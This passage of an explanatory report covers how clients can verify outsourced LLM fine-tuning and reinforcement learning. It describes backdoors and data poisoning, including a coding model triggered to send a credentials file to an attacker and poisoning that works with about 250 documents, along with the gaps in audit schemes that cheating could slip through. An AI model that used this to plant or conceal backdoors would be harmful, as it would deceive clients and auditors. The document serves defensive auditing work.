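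But the recipe itself can contain the backdoor. The consultancy could mix poisoned examples into the credit data, or propose an architecture with a small extra network that detects the trigger. The client in BadNets prevented this second, easy attack by fixing the architecture. A second expert could review the recipe and, for each unusual element, train a version of the model without it. If the model is just as accurate without the extra data or layers, the bank should leave them out. If accuracy falls, the bank has to decide whether the improvement is worth the risk.

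No published scheme appears to verify an expert's choices directly. PAC verification comes closest because it checks a model's quality regardless of how the provider trained it, but it works only for simple models and can accept a model with a backdoor whose trigger is rare.

### Faithful training on bad inputs

Suppose a software company hires a trainer to fine-tune an open coding model to fix bugs in the company's programs. The trainer follows the contract exactly, but somebody planted a backdoor in the open model before the company chose it. An auditor who repeats the run from the same starting weights gets the same model, including the backdoor.

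*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of such a backdoor survives further training. The backdoored models responded to a certain comment in the code by issuing a command that sent a credentials file to an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned these models on clean examples for 3,000 updates, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks.

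| Model | Attack success at the start | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the small changes during reinforcement learning could be chance. Even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the model processes the comment 20 times and the outcomes are independent, the attack has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.93^{20}$). *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that several rounds of fine-tuning made typical backdoors only 50% to 70% less effective.

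The company could instead start from a model whose own training it can check. Donaghy and colleagues released OPEN-1B for this purpose, with its full pretraining dataset, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. If volunteers together repeat every step, they can establish that the published data and recipe produced the model. But OPEN-1B has only 1.6 billion parameters, so a client who wants a stronger base model has to accept one whose training is less fully documented.

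A verified training history also doesn't show that the data were clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor only slowly.

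The client's own data can cause the same problem, for example if a dishonest contractor wrote some of it. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Suppose 250 of a client's 100,000 examples contain a trigger. Someone who reads 1,000 examples at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one with the trigger, though they may not recognise it. If the client had 10 million examples and the same 250 were poisoned, the chance would be 2.5%.

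Here the client has the poisoned examples in its own copy of the data, so it can look for them with activation clustering and spectral signatures. It lacks this advantage against a dishonest trainer. The client should run such tests before it commits to the data, because the poisoned examples will count as part of the job in later checks.

In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and the auditor mostly repeats steps with unusual values. The scheme explicitly excludes harmful data that the client has agreed to. A step that trains on such data may look unusual, but the auditor's result will match the trainer's. For two runs with a secretly raised learning rate, choosing steps by their reported values would have reduced the auditor's time by 49% and 67% compared with choosing them at random. For a run with skipped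 updates, which didn't stand out, it would have increased the time by 38%. The researchers used their knowledge of each attack to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

### When the provider keeps the weights

Now suppose the bank hires a company that fine-tunes its own proprietary model and lets the bank use the result only through an interface. The bank can test the model on held-out applications, but it can't inspect the weights or have someone else clean them. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), auditors of commercial services also typically see only the user interface, without internal logs or control over how the model samples its answers. The bank can't use ordinary replay either, because the provider would have to hand over its checkpoints.

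This provider could put the backdoor outside the weights, in a few lines of code that check for amounts ending in 37 cents and return "approve" without running the model. The bank therefore needs evidence about the answers as well as the training.

AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, covers both. The provider first publishes a hash of its base model. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model over eight steps, and sends the client hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. After training, the client picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's side recomputes them and reports whether the results match the hashes. Each block is small enough to recompute on an ordinary protected processor, so the GPUs need no special protection, and the weights stay with the provider.

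Recording made the training of a 14-billion-parameter model take 11% to 28% longer and produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for 2,048 examples. Recomputing one block took between 30 seconds and about two minutes. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Jin and colleagues calculate these chances of catching a provider who concentrates its cheating in as few blocks as possible:

| What the provider does | Blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
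|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10%, all of them blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Only the first group of layers takes in the training examples, so a client worried about poisoning can check most of the relevant blocks with little work. But the client can't narrow its search this way for changes to the weights, which can be in any block.

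The client can check answers in the same way. The bank could check the requests that led to large loans, where a false approval would cost it most. But the provider would have to compute the answers with 32-bit numbers. In the common 16-bit format, rounding differences alone were often about as large as the changes needed to alter an answer, so a tampered answer could pass the check.

AFTUNE also assumes that the base model's hash is trustworthy and the protected processor is secure. The hash doesn't show that the base model is free of backdoors. If the processor is in the provider's building, the provider may be able to forge the processor's reports with the physical attacks described earlier.

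Some tests need no cooperation from the provider. Jin and colleagues mention VTUNE, in which the client adds a harmless backdoor to the training data and later tries the trigger. If the trigger has no effect, the provider probably skipped the fine-tuning. The test doesn't catch a provider who did the fine-tuning but also added something to it.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each returned answer is to that model:

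$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at word fragment $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the expected surprise if the model had written the fragment itself, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. Honest providers may use more or less randomness than the auditor assumes, but this shifts $z$ for all the answers together. The auditor adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers with $z$ above 3.

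With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected an older release of the same model.

The bank can't use this test on a model whose weights it has never seen. The test is more useful to a client who can download its fine-tuned weights but pays the provider to host the model. Even then, the test would probably miss a backdoored copy that behaves differently from the original only on triggered inputs.

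### Reinforcement learning

Suppose the education start-up wants a mathematics tutor and orders reinforcement learning. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each problem. A program or a second model, called a reward model, scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The start-up can specify the problems in advance but not the answers, because they depend on the model's weights when it writes them. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues is limited to supervised learning, so it doesn't help here either.

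If generating answers, scoring them and updating the model happen in a fixed order, an auditor with identical chips and software can in principle reproduce the same answers. Many systems overlap these stages to keep the chips busy, which makes the result depend on timing. In *RollVerify* (2026), the trainer stops a round once it has enough finished answers and lets the next version of the model complete the unfinished ones, so one answer can contain passages from several versions. To repeat the run, an auditor would need to know which version wrote each passage, which random numbers it used, and which update used the answer.

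*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a record of this kind for experiments in two test environments. The record links every interaction and weight update in a chain of hashes so that others can replay the events, but the paper doesn't claim that the program writing the record was honest. With such a record, an auditor can treat the answers and scores as fixed and repeat each weight update as an ordinary training step. The client still needs other evidence that the right model wrote the answers and that the scores are correct.

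Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *INTELLECT-2*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by strangers' computers. Each computer recorded compact fingerprints of the model's internal values as the model wrote, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted validator then ran the finished answer through the model and compared the resulting values with the fingerprints. Checking an answer this way is up to 100 times faster than writing it, because the validator can process all the words at once. Further checks made sure the computers used the assigned problems and didn't cut answers short to save work.

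These checks leave some room for manipulation. An attacker's computer could perhaps generate 50 honest answers and submit the one that helps the attack most, much as Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor by choosing among genuine examples. The system also checked that reported rewards were within set limits, but a reward within those limits can still be wrong. Jaghouar and colleagues updated the weights on their own trusted machines, whereas the start-up would be hiring someone to do that.

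In *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a reward-model service returns each score with a cryptographic proof that ties it to a particular request, committed weights and numerical settings. This lets an auditor detect when the service passes off a cheaper model's score or reuses an old one. In tests on models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the auditor's checks rejected all 13 kinds of tampering. A generic proof of the computation still passed after six kinds of substitution, such as a change of request or model, because it didn't cover those details.

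The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, which changes the scores slightly. The proved and ordinary versions of a reward model ranked the same answer higher in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers. An auditor can check a proof in two to five seconds, but producing one took from 50 seconds for the smallest model to 206 seconds for the largest. A run with 1,000 rounds of 256 answers needs 256,000 scores. At those rates, proving them all on one machine would take 148 to 611 days.

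Liao and colleagues therefore recommend the system for delayed audits and payment disputes. The service could commit to all its scores and then prove a random 1% of them, which would take about 1.5 to 6 days. Such a sample, like the 1% of updates that Training Witnesses tests, would expose widespread cheating but would probably miss it if only a few scores were false.

The proof also starts after the service has converted the text into numbers, so it doesn't establish that those numbers represent the tutor's answer. It doesn't show that the reward model scores answers well, either. If the reward model has a backdoor and gives top marks to any answer that praises a certain politician, every proof will still be valid, and the tutor will learn to praise the politician. For mathematics, the start-up can avoid the reward model by checking final answers with a short program on its own computer.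 It can't do this for qualities that a program can't easily score, such as clear explanation.

The start-up may also want to know whether the trainer used problems that were not in the order. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes a way to infer from the released model whether a particular problem was used in training. The auditor must first suspect a specific problem, and problems that the model could already solve before training may leave little trace.
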